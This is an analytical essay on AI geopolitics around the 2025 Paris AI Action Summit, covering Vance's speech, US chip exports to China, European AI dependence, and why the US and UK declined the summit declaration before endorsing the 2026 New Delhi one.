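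By contrast, Europe did not give way on the DSA, which Vance had attacked by name. Two days after the speech, the Commission brought a voluntary code on disinformation into the DSA's framework. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. Vance had written the day before that the EU was going to fine X "for not engaging in censorship". The Commission fined X for selling blue check marks that misled users about who had been verified, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data. None of these grounds involves removing anyone's opinion. But the Commission was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and manipulation, and a decision on that could come much closer to the censorship Vance feared.

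Ten days after the Paris speech, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. In December 2025, the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. Vance's "will not accept" was therefore a fairly accurate forecast of American policy, but it did not stop the EU from enforcing the law.

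### The "authoritarian master"

Vance's warning about cheap cameras and 5G equipment depends on buyers building the equipment into their networks, where it is expensive to replace. The state that controls the supplier can then spy through the equipment or threaten to disrupt it, so the buyer loses more than it saved.

Vance's examples, 5G equipment and surveillance cameras, pointed to China. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sell 5G equipment around the world, and Hikvision and Dahua, also Chinese, are among the largest makers of surveillance cameras. No other authoritarian country exports both on a similar scale. The United States had restricted all four companies for years.

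The warning about replacement costs is well supported. In 2020, Britain told its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to help small American carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The warning about spying rests more on what China could do than on proven cases involving this equipment. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and an outside buyer can hardly check whether they have, which is a good enough reason to be careful with a national telephone network.

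The analogy with AI is looser. A phone operator depends on its supplier for repairs and updates for years. Someone who uses a Chinese chatbot through an app also depends on the supplier and sends it data, so Vance's saying about being the product fits fairly well. But a company can download an open model such as DeepSeek's and run it on its own machines without sending anything to China. The supplier can't switch that model off, though the model might still give censored answers or contain hidden flaws.

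On 10 February, before Vance spoke, Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He also invited developers from around the world to a conference in Shanghai.

China's foreign ministry responded on 12 February, when an AFP reporter asked about Vance's remarks on authoritarian regimes. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China supported open-source AI and helped developing countries build up their abilities. He added that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and "overstretching the concept of national security" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). He did not respond to the charge that such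 regimes use AI to control their citizens, or to the charge about subsidies.

### Selling chips to China

Vance promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". Advanced chips are the most important of those pathways, because China cannot yet make enough good ones itself. The administration has been inconsistent in restricting China's access to them.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American export limits, which stopped the sales. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip in China. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated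 that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned Trump's decision into a rule. Officials would consider applications to sell the H200 case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. The rule limits the volume of sales, requires testing in the United States and forbids military use. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

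The administration defends the chip sales by arguing that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get them "addicted" to it. This is the strategy Vance had warned about in Paris, with America as the supplier. Beijing apparently saw it that way too, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. If China keeps developing its own chips anyway, which seems likely, the sales mostly give its AI companies more computing power in the meantime. The administration did pursue smugglers and withhold the best chips, but it also allowed sales of chips that its predecessor had blocked, which is hard to reconcile with what Vance promised.

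### The partner of choice

Vance also promised that America would be the "partner of choice" for countries adopting AI. At first, the administration took steps to keep this promise. In May 2025 the administration scrapped a Biden rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. In July Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications.

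In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The company found it impractical to exclude only some users of a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the mood days later, as G7 leaders gathered in Evian and Paris prepared to host the VivaTech trade fair. Europeans had worried for years about relying on American AI, and now they had lost access to some of it because of a decision in Washington.

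An order against foreign nationals treats a Dutch engineer like a Chinese one, so it is a poor way to reward countries for siding with the United States. Depending on the United States is still different from depending on China, because American companies can challenge their government in court and nobody suggested that Anthropic had infiltrated its customers' networks. But a European business whose software stops working has much the same problem whatever the motive, and Vance's advice about cheap foreign technology gave it no reason to expect this from an ally.

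The obvious way for Europe to become independent in AI is to build its own. In Paris, von der Leyen had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four very large computing centres. By June 2026, the company people mentioned most often was Mistral, a French developer that the French government champions. Critics elsewhere in the EU thought one national champion was a weak basis for the continent's independence.

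## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration

On the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration of about 800 words. Unlike the European laws he attacked in the speech, it does not bind companies or carry large fines, and a government could sign it without changing any laws.

### The text

The French presidency released the declaration as the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In it the signatories affirmed six priorities:

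- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for workers and for growth
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Vance could easily have accepted some of the declaration. He also wanted innovation, and he had warned against a market controlled by a few large companies.

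The practical steps were small. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed a promise from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

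The declaration's passage on trust and safety has three sentences. In it, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on both, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.

The EU's member states had approved the text on 6 February as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). But Italy reserved the right to decide later about the public interest platform, because it had too few details. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

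### Who signed

China, India, Japan, Canada, Australia and all 27 EU members signed the declaration. News reports put the total number of signatories at 60 or 61. The confusion began with the French presidency, whose first list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. The list published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, or 60 signatories with the EU and the African Union Commission. The figure of 61 may come from the first list, where the European Commission is number 61, after UNESCO and the UN.

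Four other countries that had joined the Bletchley declaration are missing from the list of Paris signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that several Bletchley countries besides Britain and America had "refused to sign". They may have refused, but a country could also be missing because its government was slow or did not care much.

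### The American refusal

The US government gave no formal reasons for not signing. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted that Washington had not immediately explained its decision, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. The available explanations are either inferred from the speech or come from anonymous sources.

Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, explained the US refusal by citing Vance's remarks on excessive regulation and censorship. The declaration contains no regulations, so this explanation, though a natural guess, would be more convincing if the administration feared that a vague statement now would lead to international rules later.

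Unnamed sources gave more specific explanations. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, 2025). The Times (2025) reported that the US had pushed to remove wording about international frameworks and about AI being "inclusive" and "sustainable". According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times also reported that the US had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk, but it discusses energy and the environment and refers to the UN several times.

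The United States was probably not the reason the declaration left out existential risk. *Leaked* (2025), an article on the AI news site Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January that did not mention it either. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, had dismissed such dangers as "science fiction".

These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with one another and with the administration's policy. On his first day back in office, Trump had ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and an end to federal diversity programmes. Transformer predicted the week before the summit that the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" might keep the administration from signing. The wording was probably a large part of the reason, though nobody in the government said so on the record.

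China's signature is a weaker explanation for the American decision not to sign, because the United States had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside China less than two years earlier. But Olson (2025), a technology columnist, thought the likely cause was growing American paranoia about China after DeepSeek.

Vance's delegation did not include the government's specialists in testing frontier models. A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed to Reuters that two of its officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, accompanied him. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration had cancelled plans to send officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including representatives of the US AI Safety Institute. Reuters cited unnamed people close to the plans,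 and neither department responded to its questions. The cancellations suggest that the administration had little interest in discussing safety in Paris, but they do not explain why it rejected a declaration that contained little about safety.

### The British refusal

A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

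The British government denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told reporters they were "not aware of the US reasons or position" (The Guardian, 2025). That is a little hard to believe, since Transformer had publicly described the likely American objections days before.

The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the two reasons almost word for word in a letter of 24 July 2025 to Lord Effingham, who had asked about the matter in the House of Lords. She did not say which security questions the declaration should have addressed. She added that the government intended to introduce AI legislation, a position quite different from Vance's.

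The British complaint is fair as a description of the text. The declaration lists existing forums on AI governance and calls for them to coordinate, but does not say which should do what. It does not discuss national security.

But the footnote makes the second reason less convincing. One would not expect a declaration that covers only civil uses to deal with defence. According to the footnote, the earlier summits had the same limit, and Britain hosted the first of them. The footnote already appears in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, so it cannot have been a late surprise.

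Britain could reply that national security covers more than military use. A criminal or a hostile state can use an ordinary commercial model to attack a hospital's computers, and the governments at Bletchley had worried about that sort of misuse. This answer is reasonable, but it is weaker because ministers did not give it.

Other British sources gave slightly different accounts. One government source told Reuters that the declaration contained language Britain had been unable to change, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025). A person close to the government suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". That sounds closer to the reported American objection than to the official British one, which was that the text did too little.

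### What Britain signed instead

The British government pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. These were different documents from the three statements described in *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It reports that the US and the UK signed none of the three, which were the main declaration, a statement on AI at work and a statement on military AI that only 26 countries backed.

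France launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with two UN agencies to reduce AI's environmental impact. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain among ten supporting governments. Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (2025) also named Britain as a participant when it announced that Norway was joining.

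The other was *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis by the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed the guidance, which is not binding. It explains how attackers can corrupt a model's training data or extract confidential information from the model, and it advises organisations to limit the use of AI for critical automated actions.

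The US government is on neither list, so Britain did break with Washington in Paris on sustainability, one of the subjects the Americans reportedly wanted out of the declaration. This is decent evidence that Britain did not simply copy the American objections. It is weaker evidence that Britain would have refused to sign even if the United States had signed, because joining a coalition for dialogue was unlikely to annoy Trump, whereas signing the main declaration would have left the United States more isolated.

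Britain also had reason to be careful. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with both Washington and the EU, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025) noted. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Most likely, the government had real reservations and the American refusal made it much easier to act on them.

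### Against the refusal, and against the text

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, condemned the decision. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. He was mainly worried about AI-generated misinformation, and the declaration contains only one short promise about it.

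The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticized both sides. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with in the text. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and provided no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

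UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed Britain's refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to reconcile environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy, and was glad to keep opportunities to work with American partners. The environmental question cannot have been the government's main concern, since Britain joined the sustainability coalition at the same summit.

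Many of the people who cared most about AI safety disliked the declaration, so refusing to sign it was not the same as opposing AI safety. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute found the text vague and unambitious, so it urged countries not to sign. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

One specific complaint about the Paris declaration was that it did not mention risk thresholds. In Seoul, governments had agreed to work on defining the point at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe unless someone reduced it, and they had hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. A government that wanted to continue the work of the Bletchley summit could therefore have refused to sign in good conscience. The official British reasons come close to this position, but the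 reported American objections do not.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Both countries endorsed the declaration at the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, which India held a year later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported endorsements from 86 countries and two organisations. A later copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) from the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, including the US, the UK, China, Russia and Iran, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 endorsers in all, so governments apparently kept joining.

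The text covers access to AI, economic growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" projects such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris declaration. The words "inclusive", "sustainable", "safety" and "governance" do not appear, and the United Nations is not mentioned.

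This supports what the unnamed sources said about the American refusal in Paris. The administration was willing to endorse a broad international statement, even alongside China, when the wording it had reportedly objected to was gone. The evidence is circumstantial, because other things had also changed in a year, including the host.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration in 2026 is harder to reconcile with its official reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text provides no clarity on global governance, and on security it does little more than acknowledge the subject's importance. If those gaps were serious enough to stop Britain from signing in 2025, they should have stopped it in 2026. The government could argue that a text with fewer promises on governance needs less clarity about it, but the more obvious difference is that the United States also signed in New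 Delhi.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit, which included State and Commerce department officials, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation from safety to opportunity, and stated the American position much more plainly than anyone had in Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance had to be local because people in different countries have different needs, and that international efforts were often either symbolic or sacrificed "national self-determination". He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses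 for bureaucracy.

Kratsios said that policies that protect the public interest were necessary to earn trust in AI, and he favoured regulating particular uses and industries. But he objected to international bodies, and singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the signatories in Paris had promised to start, for its "general atmosphere of fear".

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and brought together all 193 UN member states, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.
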